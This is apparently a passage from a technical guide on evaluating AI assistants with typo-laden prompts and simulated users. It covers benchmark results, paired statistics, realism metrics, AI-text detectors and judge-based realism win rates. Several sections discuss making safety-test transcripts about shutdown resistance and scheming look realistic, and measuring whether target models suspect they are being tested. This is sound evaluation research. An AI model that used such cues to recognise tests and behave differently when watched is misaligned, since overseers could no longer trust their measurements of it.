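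Surface noise is only part of what makes real messages difficult. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) sorted the problems in a large set of logs of people using AI agents to find those that were both common and damaging. Its categories for users include requests with missing constraints, contradictions between turns, irrelevant information and changes of subject. Rules that alter letters can't produce these problems, so a rule-based program only adds typos to requests that are otherwise complete and consistent.

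### Typos across languages

According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the 2023 benchmark PromptRobust found that minor changes such as typos reduced performance by roughly 20% to 33%. Those results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe much older models.

With MulTypo, Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, in 12 languages. They put typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words of each question and left the task instructions clean. At 10%, the assistant versions lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their clean scores, averaged over tasks and languages. The largest Gemma and OLMo models lost less than the smallest ones, but size made no consistent difference for Qwen.

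The averages combine very different results across languages. At the same 10% rate, Gemma's average score rose slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian. Qwen lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali. Across tasks, models handled the noise fairly well when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but did much worse on maths problems that take several steps.

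The choice of rules for generating typos can change the results considerably. In a side experiment, they gave one Gemma model the same tasks with three kinds of typo: random ones, MulTypo's, and real ones from Wikipedia's edit history. With typos in 40% of words, the model's maths score was 26.0 with random typos, 36.2 with the Wikipedia ones and 42.7 with MulTypo's. Random typos therefore exaggerated the damage. But MulTypo may understate it, because the model scored higher with MulTypo's typos than with the Wikipedia ones in 13 of 15 comparisons. Part of that gap may arise because the Wikipedia collection also includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning.

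In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MulTypo on larger models. They also used rules to rewrite prompts to resemble the English of beginners from eight first-language backgrounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Clean | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Arabic speaker's English | Arabic speaker's English, 70% typos |
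|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 65.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 62.6 | 55.3 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 | 58.7 | 54.0 | 50.1 | 47.6 | 42.1 |

Typos at a 10% rate lowered GPT-5.2's score by less than a point and Llama's by more than ten. The second-language rewriting lowered every model's score far more than these typos did. French speakers' English did the least harm, but it still lowered GPT-5.2's score by 12 points. Most non-native speakers would probably see smaller losses, because the researchers chose the lowest proficiency level to make the effect easy to detect. If the rewriting made some questions unclear, even a perfect model would lose points on them.

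For GPT-5.2, the losses from the two kinds of noise add up almost exactly. Typos at 70% lowered its score by 4.9 points, the Arabic speaker's English by 16.9, and both together by 21.6. The paper's text reports a much larger overlap for this model, but its own scores don't support that. For Llama, the separate losses add up to 40.7 points, but the combined loss was 27.1, perhaps because its score was already approaching the level of guessing.

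The effect of the same typos varied widely across other tests. At 70%, GPT-5.2's win rate against reference answers on open-ended requests fell only from 92.2% to 91.4%. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows precise instructions, fell from 78.4% to 52.9%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring. If an instruction asks for the word "deposit" and a typo turns it into "depsoit", a model that writes "depsoit" as instructed fails, because the checker still looks for the original word.

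### Medical questions

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med on patients' questions. Some came with GPT-4's summaries of cancer cases and others from a medical forum on Reddit. An assistant may give different advice when it receives the same question twice, so the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation:

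excess change = share of cases where clean and noisy advice differ − share where two clean runs differ

In advice on whether patients should look after themselves at home, typos produced an excess change of 7.0 percentage points, lower case 6.0, and more emotional or colloquial wording 12.9. Not every change is a mistake, but a model also wrongly switched to advising self-care at home more often, by 1.8 points with typos, 4.6 with lower case and 5.9 with emotional or colloquial wording.

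In a separate test on 1,333 cases, typos lowered the accuracy of diagnoses by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on how the conversation was set up. Swapping the patient's gender, adding spaces and using capitals had similar effects, so the loss is hard to attribute to misspelling in particular. The smallest Llama model both rewrote the questions in a different tone and classified the advice, so its mistakes could have affected those results. The models are also old now.

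In a later study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and five models decide whether patients needed home care, a visit or a test. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority decisions in 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did, but its agreement fell by 10.1 percentage points when the wording was colourful. Because the rewriting might have made some patients seem sicker, and so justified different advice, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over two changes of tone and two of gender, agreement still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, while it rose by 0.8 for the physicians. The study didn't test typos, and GPT-4o wrote the altered versions.

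Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, found that putting health questions into everyday words lowered scores by only 1.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 for adding a false health claim. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), the score of a system that looks up trial results changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 points when questions used lower case, brand names or abbreviations, but fell by 5.9 points when a clinical term contained a typo. Which word contains a typo can therefore matter more than how many typos there are.

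These results suggest that a few typos only slightly reduce a strong model's performance on ordinary English questions. Typos can do much more harm with a small model, in some other languages, or when they are in the one word the answer depends on. The strongest model in these studies is GPT-5.2, so newer models need to be tested separately.

### A paired test with numbers

In a paired design, the target model answers each question twice, once from the clean prompt and once from the noisy version. Suppose a tester does this with 500 questions and gets these invented results:

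| | Noisy answer right | Noisy answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answer right | 400 | 40 |
| Clean answer wrong | 15 | 45 |

The model gets 440 of 500 clean prompts right (88%) and 415 of 500 noisy ones (83%). The net loss is (40 − 15) / 500, or 5 percentage points.

McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses only the 55 questions whose outcome changed between versions, because the 445 with the same outcome in both give no evidence of which version is harder. If noise made no difference, each of the 55 would be equally likely to change in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would then be about 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 2.1 to 7.9 points.

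If the tester had used 500 clean questions and 500 different noisy ones and gotten the same scores, the interval would have run from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. Some of the difference could then have come from one set having harder questions, a source of error that pairing removes.

The net loss also doesn't show how often answers change. Here 55 of 500 answers (11%) switched between right and wrong, though some would have switched without any typos. The tester can estimate how many by running the clean prompts a second time. If 18 answers become wrong and 17 become right in that run, ordinary variation probably accounts for most of the 55 changes, but it doesn't explain the net loss of 25, because its gains and losses nearly cancel out.

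Making ten noisy versions of each question in a set of 500 pairs doesn't produce 5,000 independent pairs, since a hard question is likely to be hard in all ten versions. The tester should average the ten results for each question, then compare questions using a statistical test suited to averages.

### Combining rules and sampled messages

Comparing clean questions with copies that have noise added by rules shows how much the noise changes the assistant's score on those questions. It doesn't show how well the assistant will do with its users, who also phrase things differently and leave things out. Messages sampled from a base model or a user language model are closer to what users write, but their wording, content and difficulty all change together, so you can't tell which change caused a lower score.

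Testers can connect the two methods by sampling messages and correcting only their spelling, punctuation and casing. Each sampled message and its corrected copy form a pair whose noise comes from a model of real writing. If testers also have a complete, tidy request for the same intent, they can split the total performance gap into two parts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant correctly handles 88% of the tidy requests, 79% of the corrected messages and 77% of the uncorrected ones. Spelling, punctuation and casing then account for 2 of the 11 points lost, and wording and missing information for the other 9, so training the assistant to tolerate misspellings would recover little of the loss.

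For the rule-based part, the typo rate should come from a reference corpus and vary between messages, with one or two higher rates as a stress test. The tester also has to check that each altered prompt still has the same correct answer. Changing one letter can turn "not" into "now", and dropping a digit can turn 15 mg into 5 mg. Leaving numbers, negations, code and quoted text unaltered prevents most of these errors. Someone who hasn't seen the clean version should then answer the noisy one, or at least say what the writer is asking. If the answer differs, or the person can't tell what the writer meant, the tester should drop the pair from the comparison. The tester should finish this check before seeing the target model's results, so that they can't influence which pairs stay.

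However, protecting too many words from typos makes the test easy. Excluding every medical term would also exclude the kind of typo that lowered scores by 5.9 points in the clinical study. A misspelled drug name should stay if a pharmacist would still be certain which drug it meant. If it could mean two drugs, the assistant should ask which one, and the prompt belongs in a separate test of whether it does.

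A judge model grading the replies should see the clean prompt, whether the assistant received the clean or the noisy version. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* warns that noisy text distorts measurements of judges' own biases, and a judge that misreads the question could mark down a good reply. When a sampled message leaves out details, the judge should see the message but not the fuller intent behind it. Otherwise, it may penalise the assistant for not knowing something the user never mentioned.

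## Checking whether simulated messages are realistic

Testers can check a simulator's realism with simple counts, trained classifiers or judge models. Simple counts take almost no compute, while a strong judge model has to process thousands of transcripts. A simulator can do well on one check and badly on another, so whether its messages seem realistic often depends on which check testers use.

### Counting words, turns and errors

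The easiest check compares basic statistics of simulated conversations with those of a reference corpus. Liu and colleagues did this for seven simulators as part of REALSIM, their framework for evaluating simulated users. A model summarised the task in each of their thousand real conversations in fewer than 20 words, such as creating a résumé for an accounts assistant. Each simulator then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The table shows results for UserLM-8b and three assistant models whose prompts told them only that they were a human user.

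| User | Turns | Words per conversation | Vocabulary score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | 59.0 | 9.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 7.4 | 90 | 21.4 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 418 | 112.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 153.4 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 112.6 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.2's average error rate is close to the real one, but two sets of values can have similar averages and still match poorly. Liu and colleagues also computed the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the values in one set would have to shift to match the other. For GPT-4o-mini, the distance was 7.1, the same as the difference between the averages, so it simply made too few errors. For GPT-5.2, the averages differed by only 0.7 but the distance was 4.0, so its errors must have been spread across conversations quite differently from real users' errors.

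The rules of a simulation can also create or prevent a match between simulated and real messages. Every simulator had to continue until the fourth turn and stop after the tenth, which limited how far the number of turns could differ. UserLM-8b ran with its recommended filters, which capped each message at 25 words and partly explain its low word count.

The vocabulary score measures roughly how much text appears before the wording becomes repetitive. The assistants scored at least about twice as high as real users, although Naous and colleagues had found that assistants' opening messages were less varied than real ones. Both results can be true because an assistant uses many different words within a long message but starts one conversation much like the next. Testers should therefore measure variety both within and between conversations.

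### Comparing what users do

REALSIM covers eight dimensions at three levels, and only the first level concerns the form of the text.

| Level | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Surface form | Length; readability and vocabulary; errors |
| Communicative function | Type of request; feedback on the assistant's replies |
| User state | Emotion; personal details; knowledge of the subject |

A model labels each message with its type of request and any feedback, for example. Liu and colleagues then compare the labels using the total variation distance:

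TV = ½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

P(c) is the share of real messages with label c, and Q(c) is the share of simulated messages with that label. Suppose 10% of real messages and 50% of simulated ones praise the assistant, and the rest contain no feedback. The distance is 40 points, because 40% of the simulated messages would need a different label for the two sets to match. The study measured feedback distances of 6.7 points for UserLM-8b, 27.5 for GPT-5.2 and 45.4 for GPT-4o-mini.

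The simulated users were generally easier to deal with than real users. They praised the assistant more and volunteered more about their relationships and plans. They also asked for different things. When applying for jobs, real users mostly wanted the assistant to write or edit a document, while the users simulated by GPT-4o-mini kept asking how to improve a résumé.

Adding a persona suited to each task, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes", made some of this worse. It raised GPT-5.2's distance for personal details from 58.0 to 91.5 and its words per conversation from 659 to 2,102.

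The dataset covers 16 domains, from cybersecurity to song writing, so Liu and colleagues could also check whether simulators adapted to the task. Across domains, the number of words that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 wrote had almost no correlation with the number that real users wrote, while UserLM-8b's correlation was 0.42. But UserLM-8b did not reproduce some differences between domains. For example, real users expressed more sadness when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names.

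Some of the mismatches occur because the task summaries are short. In one real conversation, the user described a diabetic patient with a five-day cough, listed the vital signs and asked about the diagnosis. The summary included only that the user wanted a diagnosis for a patient's case, so no simulator could have recovered the original patient from it. UserLM-8b invented a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack.

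Liu and colleagues checked the model's labels for 90 conversations by hand. About 77% of its labels for the type of request were correct, but it labelled only 15 messages as explicit complaints, too few to establish how well it detects them. UserLM-8b also had an advantage because its training data came from WildChat, which supplied part of the reference corpus. Since the real users had talked to older assistants than GPT-4o-mini, some of the simulated users' extra praise may have been deserved.

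### Plausible messages in the wrong proportions

A set of messages can be unrealistic even if every message in it is plausible. Suppose half of real opening messages are terse and half are detailed, and a simulator writes both kinds perfectly but makes only 10% of its messages terse. The total variation distance between the distributions of real and simulated messages is then 0.4.

This distance also limits how well anyone could identify the simulated messages one at a time. If half of the messages in a test are real, the best possible accuracy is

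accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

or 70% in this example. The best strategy is to call every terse message real and every detailed one simulated. Someone who reads a few messages without knowing the true proportions has no reason to suspect any of them.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of failure in 24 simulators. It distinguishes *low recall*, when a simulator leaves out things real users do, from *low precision*, when a simulator does things real users rarely do. The simulator in the example has low recall for terse messages.

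They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had each simulator pursue the same goals. A model then described each user's behaviour, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. Another model converted the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that a program could sort similar ones into 500 clusters. If P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster c, and M(c) is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

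JS = ½ Σ P(c) log( P(c) / M(c) ) + ½ Σ Q(c) log( Q(c) / M(c) )

The divergence is zero when the shares match and grows as they differ more. Two samples of real users also differ somewhat, so Mehri and colleagues matched each conversation with another WildChat user's conversation about a similar goal and measured the divergence between those two sets. The first row of the table gives this baseline.

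| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

Even the best simulators were far from the baseline. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives and rejecting proposed solutions, but it rarely wrote terse, businesslike orders and added too many greetings and thanks. In a preliminary test on writing, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B came closer to real users than its assistant version did.

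The behaviour descriptions were essential. When Mehri and colleagues compared the conversation text directly, every simulator seemed close to real users because the simulated conversations covered the same subjects as the real ones.

A simple classifier could use the descriptions to distinguish real users from simulated ones with 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. The formula above implies that 90.9% accuracy requires a total variation distance of at least 0.82. Some of that distance may be because the real and simulated users were responding to different assistants.

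Mixing simulators can help if they have different faults. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation reduced the divergence to 0.226, lower than either achieved alone. Mixing Gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which behave similarly, gave a worse result than Gemma alone.

Even when the overall proportions match, testers still need to check whether each conversation is both natural and faithful to the task. Gul and colleagues point out that a simulator could score well on average for both qualities without producing a single usable conversation. For example, half of its users might explain the whole task in stiff prose while the other half sound natural but omit most of it.

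### Discriminators and AI-text detectors

Testers can train a discriminator on their own simulator's messages or use a commercial AI-text detector such as Pangram.

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how an early version of Pangram was trained to distinguish text by people from text by language models. Emi and Spero find human texts that the detector wrongly flags, have a language model write a matching text for each, and retrain the detector with both. They tested it on many kinds of text, including essays, books, news, emails and short answers to questions, but not on messages to chatbots. Pangram is also closed-source, so testers can't retrain it on such messages or examine how it reached a score.

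Detectors can disagree even about long texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles and found that they agreed on 88.2%. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram classified the article as AI-written and GPTZero classified it as human-written.

Short messages are harder to identify as simulated because each word provides only a little evidence. Suppose each word of a simulated message is, on average, 1.1 times as probable from a simulator as from a person, and treat the words as independent. If the odds start even, four words raise the odds that the message is simulated to 1.1⁴, or about 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 59%. After 100 words, the odds are nearly 14,000 to 1.

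Gul and colleagues therefore joined each user's messages until they had just over 100 words, or used all of them if the conversation was shorter, and then ran the latest version, Pangram 4, on the combined text. This gives the detector more evidence, but the result applies to a series of messages, so it doesn't show whether someone could recognise any one of them as simulated.

People can also act as detectors, though they cost more. Testers have reason to choose judges who often write with a chatbot, because Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks…*, found that such people are good at detecting AI-generated text. Even these judges will have little evidence if a message contains only four words.

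### How a stricter detector changes the verdict

Gul and colleagues used three detectors, and the one trained on a single simulator's output is the strictest. The table gives the average score for how human each user seemed.

| User | Detector for this simulator | Detector for many simulators | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-2.0 | 9.4% | 36.1% | 59.2% |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT, before reinforcement learning | 25.3% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
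| UserLM-2.0 trained without coverage or termination rewards | 2.7% | 15.3% | 78.8% |
| UserLM-8b | 12.7% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Real users | 96.4% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

UserLM-2.0's messages seem fairly human when scored by Pangram, but a detector trained on UserLM-2.0's output finds them obviously simulated. Pangram also scored UserLM-2.0 well above UserLM-8b, while the strictest detectors scored it slightly below. The version trained without the coverage and termination rewards came within seven points of real users on Pangram, but the detector trained on that version's output identified its messages as simulated almost every time.

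Fooling one detector is weak evidence of realism, because it shows only that the messages lack the signs that this detector learned to recognise. A simulator can replace those signs with new ones. Pangram, for example, may detect the polished prose of assistants but miss that a simulated user always adds requirements in the same order. The risk of missing such signs is greatest when developers have used a detector as a reward for training the simulator.

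A low score is more informative, provided the detector also gives real users high scores. But the difference the detector has found may be irrelevant to the test. If the real messages date from 2023 and the simulated ones mention products from 2026, a discriminator can tell them apart by learning product names. Matching the real and simulated messages by subject and period reduces this problem. Testers should also read the messages that the discriminator classified most confidently, since irrelevant clues are often easy to see in them.

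### The realism win rate

Instead of training a classifier, testers can show a judge model one real and one simulated transcript and ask which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of these comparisons that the simulated transcript wins. At 50%, the judge does not consistently rate either kind as more realistic.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to evaluate simulated safety tests of coding assistants. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar one for simulated users in maths tutoring and document writing.

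The win rate requires no training and can take in the whole conversation, but it depends heavily on the judge. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had each target model judge transcripts of its own simulated tests. Without any of their improvements, the tests had a win rate of 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Claude Opus 4.7. The transcripts also differed between models, but Haiku still seems to have judged poorly, since it chose the simulated transcript over the real one about two times out of three.

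The order in which a judge sees the transcripts also matters. Menon studied this in 2026 in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). Menon generated ten transcripts of safety tests, five about resisting shutdown and five about scheming, and paired each with ten real WildChat conversations. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, compared every pair three times in each order.

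Both judges favoured the simulated transcript more often when it came second. The order changed win rates by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet as the judge and by 7 to 9 with Opus. In one case, Sonnet wrote that a transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but judged the same transcript to be genuine research work when it came second.

Menon also had the judges rate each transcript separately from 0 to 10. No simulated transcript had a higher average rating than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. In direct comparisons, the win rates were 28% to 45% with Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% with Opus, even after balancing the order. Part of the gap between the two methods may be noise, because averaging three attempts per rating smooths out occasional mistakes, while every mistaken comparison counts as a win. Noise could explain Opus's win rates more easily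 than Sonnet's, which are much higher.

Menon leaves open which method better reflects whether a model would notice a test on its own. A deployed assistant has no second transcript to compare, but usually nobody asks it whether its conversation is real either. The results come from two judge models from one developer and ten simulated transcripts full of software output, so the effect of order may differ in short chats.

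### Balancing the order

Suppose a tester has 200 pairs of transcripts and asks the judge about each pair twice, once in each order. In this invented example, the results are:

| Outcome for the simulated transcript | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Wins in both orders | 25 |
| Wins only when second | 65 |
| Wins only when first | 5 |
| Loses in both orders | 105 |

The simulated transcript wins 90 of 200 comparisons when it comes second (45%) and 30 of 200 when it comes first (15%). The position-balanced win rate is the average:

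(45% + 15%) / 2 = 30%

A tester who always put the simulated transcript second would have reported 45% and perhaps concluded that the simulator was nearly indistinguishable from real users. Choosing the order at random would give about 30% but wouldn't reveal that the judge's verdict changed with the order on 70 of the 200 pairs. Among the 130 pairs with a consistent verdict, the judge chose the simulated transcript only 19% of the time. Dou and colleagues also run each comparison in both orders, and when the verdicts conflict, they use the one the judge expressed more confidence in.

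The target win rate can differ from 50%, because some real conversations look less realistic than others. For tests that continue real sessions, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares the win rate of each continued session with that of the original. In the example, if real conversations of the same kind won 42% of comparisons, the simulator would be 12 points below the target instead of 20.

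That study's reference set also included real sessions in which the assistant misbehaved. Otherwise, the judge could have identified the tests just by looking for misbehaviour.

A large number of comparisons can make a win rate seem more certain than it is. If 200 pairs come from 10 simulated and 20 real transcripts, one odd transcript affects many pairs. The tester should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole transcripts, not individual verdicts.

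### Task fidelity and evaluation awareness

None of these measures shows whether the simulated user conveyed the intent. A believable message on the wrong subject could pass every detector. Optimising for realism can even reduce task fidelity. When Ahlqvist and colleagues repeatedly revised simulated messages to look more realistic, their tests followed the intended scenario less closely. Testers therefore have to measure task fidelity separately, for example as the share of sub-goals conveyed.

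Even when the messages are realistic, the target model may recognize a test from the scenario. The Anthropic Fellows found this in *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, where better prompts didn't make whole audits more convincing. Testers can search the target's replies and visible reasoning for statements that it suspects a test. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't state, so Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on evaluation awareness.

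Ahlqvist and colleagues consider the win rate closer to an upper limit when the target model is the judge, because a model told that one transcript is simulated will look for clues it might otherwise ignore. Running the target inside a real coding tool raised the win rate but had little effect on how often the target said it suspected a test, so the two measures can change independently. They checked their judge of stated suspicion against 65 transcripts they had labelled by hand, but had no such check for the win rate.

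### What to report together

A report on a simulator's realism should include:

- the reference corpus, any overlap with the simulator's training data, and any filters on its messages
- the distributions of length, turns, errors, vocabulary, subjects and types of request, with a second sample of real users as a baseline
- the scores from a general detector and from a discriminator trained on this simulator, alongside real users' scores
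- the realism win rate in each order, the judge and its prompt, the number of different transcripts, and the win rate of comparable real conversations
- the share of the intent that users conveyed, and the share of conversations that were both natural and complete
- how often the target model said it suspected a test, in simulated and real conversations

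## Reading an assistant's score when the user is simulated

When a simulator writes the user's messages, an assistant's score depends on both models. A lower score with a more realistic simulator may mean that the assistant has trouble with how people write, or that the simulator never explained the task properly. Both problems probably contributed to the best-known result of this kind, from the tests of UserLM-8b.

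### From 74.6% to 57.4%

Naous and colleagues chose 65 maths word problems and short Python programming tasks with answers that a program can check. GPT-4o was the assistant in every conversation. The simulated user was GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o or UserLM-8b, the model they had fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages. Each simulator received the complete task as its intent and attempted each one ten times, which made 650 conversations per simulator. The assistant succeeded if any of its answers in the conversation was correct.

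| | GPT-4o-mini as user | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's score, all tasks | 73.2% | 74.6% | 57.4% |
| Assistant's score, maths | 83% | 85% | 46% |
| Assistant's score, coding | 69% | 70% | 63% |
| Share of the task conveyed, maths | 95.1% | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Share of the task conveyed, coding | 82.8% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Conversations with an added demand | 9.5% | 1.1% | 43.8% |

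Naous and colleagues attribute the 17-point drop to realism. UserLM-8b rephrased the task and varied its pace between attempts. Its shortest conversation about a task averaged 2.1 turns and its longest 6.7, compared with 4.0 and 5.4 for GPT-4o. It also repeated necessary details in 54% of conversations, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Real users do these things too, so an assistant that handles only orderly requests should do worse with them.

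The results by type of task suggest another explanation for much of the drop, which is that UserLM-8b told the assistant less about the task. On the maths tasks, it conveyed far less than GPT-4o did, and the assistant's score fell by 39 points. On the coding tasks, the two conveyed a similar share of the task, and the score differed by only 7 points. The overall averages imply that about 20 of the tasks were maths and 45 were coding, so maths accounts for about 12 of the 17 points.

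A 20-point drop in the share of information a simulator conveys can cause a much larger drop in the assistant's score, because every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary. Suppose a problem has five pieces and a simulator conveys each one with a probability of 0.765, independently of the others. It conveys all five only 26% of the time (0.765⁵), compared with 86% for a simulator with a probability of 0.971. The assistant solved more than 26% of the problems, so UserLM-8b's omissions were probably concentrated in some conversations.

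The 7-point drop on coding is better evidence that the way messages are written matters, but it too has another possible explanation. UserLM-8b added a demand in 45.5% of coding conversations. Naous and colleagues classified 34% of the added demands as example test cases, 21% as naming rules and 20% as restrictions on how to write the program. People make such demands as well, but the scoring program still checked the original task. If its tests call a function by the original name, an assistant that follows a request to name it "rabbit" will fail.

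The 25-word limit on UserLM-8b's messages also affected the test, since the GPT simulators had no such limit. It suited the researchers' aim of studying conversations in which the task emerges gradually, but it excluded users who paste the whole problem into their first message, which would make the assistant's job easier. GPT-4o's score of 57.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how it would do with ordinary users. Naous and colleagues didn't give the 65 tasks to people, so it is unclear how much of the drop would remain with real users.

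### Separating the simulator's errors from the assistant's

Suppose a share f of conversations is faulty because the simulator left out or misstated part of the task. The overall score is

score = f × success in faulty conversations + (1 − f) × success in sound ones

In an invented example, 30 of 100 conversations are faulty, and the assistant succeeds in 30% of those and 69% of the rest. The overall score is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 69% = 57.3%, almost the same as the real result with UserLM-8b, although the assistant scores 69% with a competent user. An assistant that solved 57.3% of perfectly explained tasks would get the same score, so you can't tell the two apart from the score alone.

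To tell them apart, the tester has to check each conversation. Before the test, the tester lists the separate requirements of each task. A judge model then marks which requirements the user's messages conveyed, whether the messages contradict the task, and whether they add a demand that would change the correct answer. Naous and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to mark the requirements, but they checked its work by hand on only five conversations. The judge shouldn't be shown whether the assistant succeeded, because that could influence its decision in borderline cases. The tester can then report the assistant's success separately for sound and faulty conversations, along with the share that was faulty.

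Real users also leave things out, so discarding the faulty conversations and reporting 69% would probably overstate the assistant's score. About a fifth of the real conversations that Gul and colleagues checked failed their validity test. If 10% of real conversations about these tasks are faulty, and they are as hard for the assistant as the faulty simulated ones, a better estimate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 69% = 65.1%. To make this correction, the tester needs real conversations about similar tasks, checked by the same judge.

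Discarding faulty conversations can reverse the ranking of two assistants, because a good assistant can repair a conversation by asking for the missing information. In another invented example, the simulated user initially leaves out a requirement in 40 of 100 conversations. Assistant A asks about it and gets an answer in 30 of the 40, while assistant B never asks.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
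|---|---|---|
| Solved when the task was complete from the start | 51 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Solved after asking for the missing requirement | 24 of 30 | – |
| Solved with the requirement still missing | 0 of 10 | 4 of 40 |
| Score on all conversations | 75% | 55% |
| Score after discarding incomplete conversations | 75 of 90 (83%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |

Assistant A solves 20 more tasks than B, but B scores slightly higher after filtering. The filter removes 36 of B's 45 failures and keeps the difficult conversations in which A still succeeded. The missing maths details in the UserLM-8b experiment raise the same problem. If GPT-4o, the assistant, guessed a missing number when it could have asked for it, it is partly to blame for the wrong answer.

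Conversations are safest to discard when no assistant could have succeeded, for example because the simulator contradicts its own intent or starts writing the assistant's replies. Conversations in which the simulator leaves out information that the assistant could have asked for should stay in the test. If the simulator does this much more often than people do, the tester can give those conversations less weight.

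### The same tasks with people

Two studies from 2026 ran τ-bench with people in place of the simulator. τ-bench tests customer-service assistants for an airline and an online shop. The assistant looks up and changes records in a database, and a program compares the final database with the expected one.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. The assistant's success rate was 63.6% with people and higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%.

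The conversations suggest why. In one task, the user plays a customer who wants to return an air purifier. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the assistant asked for a name and postcode, was unsure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also polite about three times as often.

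All four models fine-tuned to simulate users or write like people, including UserLM-8b, produced scores below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following complicated role instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM-8b sometimes opened a conversation as if it were the customer-service agent. It also included 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers or email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people, so a realistic reluctance to give details can't explain the lower scores. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 for resemblance to people on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, success rates and ratings of the assistant. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

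If coding and maths follow the same pattern, GPT-4o's score with human users on the 65 tasks would be between 57.4% and 74.6%. This range is a guess based on customer service, where an order number matters more than in most conversations.

Better instructions didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after mistakes. It became less polite and spread information out more, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

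### When the averages match

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that a simulated success rate can be close to the rate with human users on average but wrong for most kinds of task. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and user. They then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, so simulated success on these 18 tasks averages exactly 50%. With human participants in the United States, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time.

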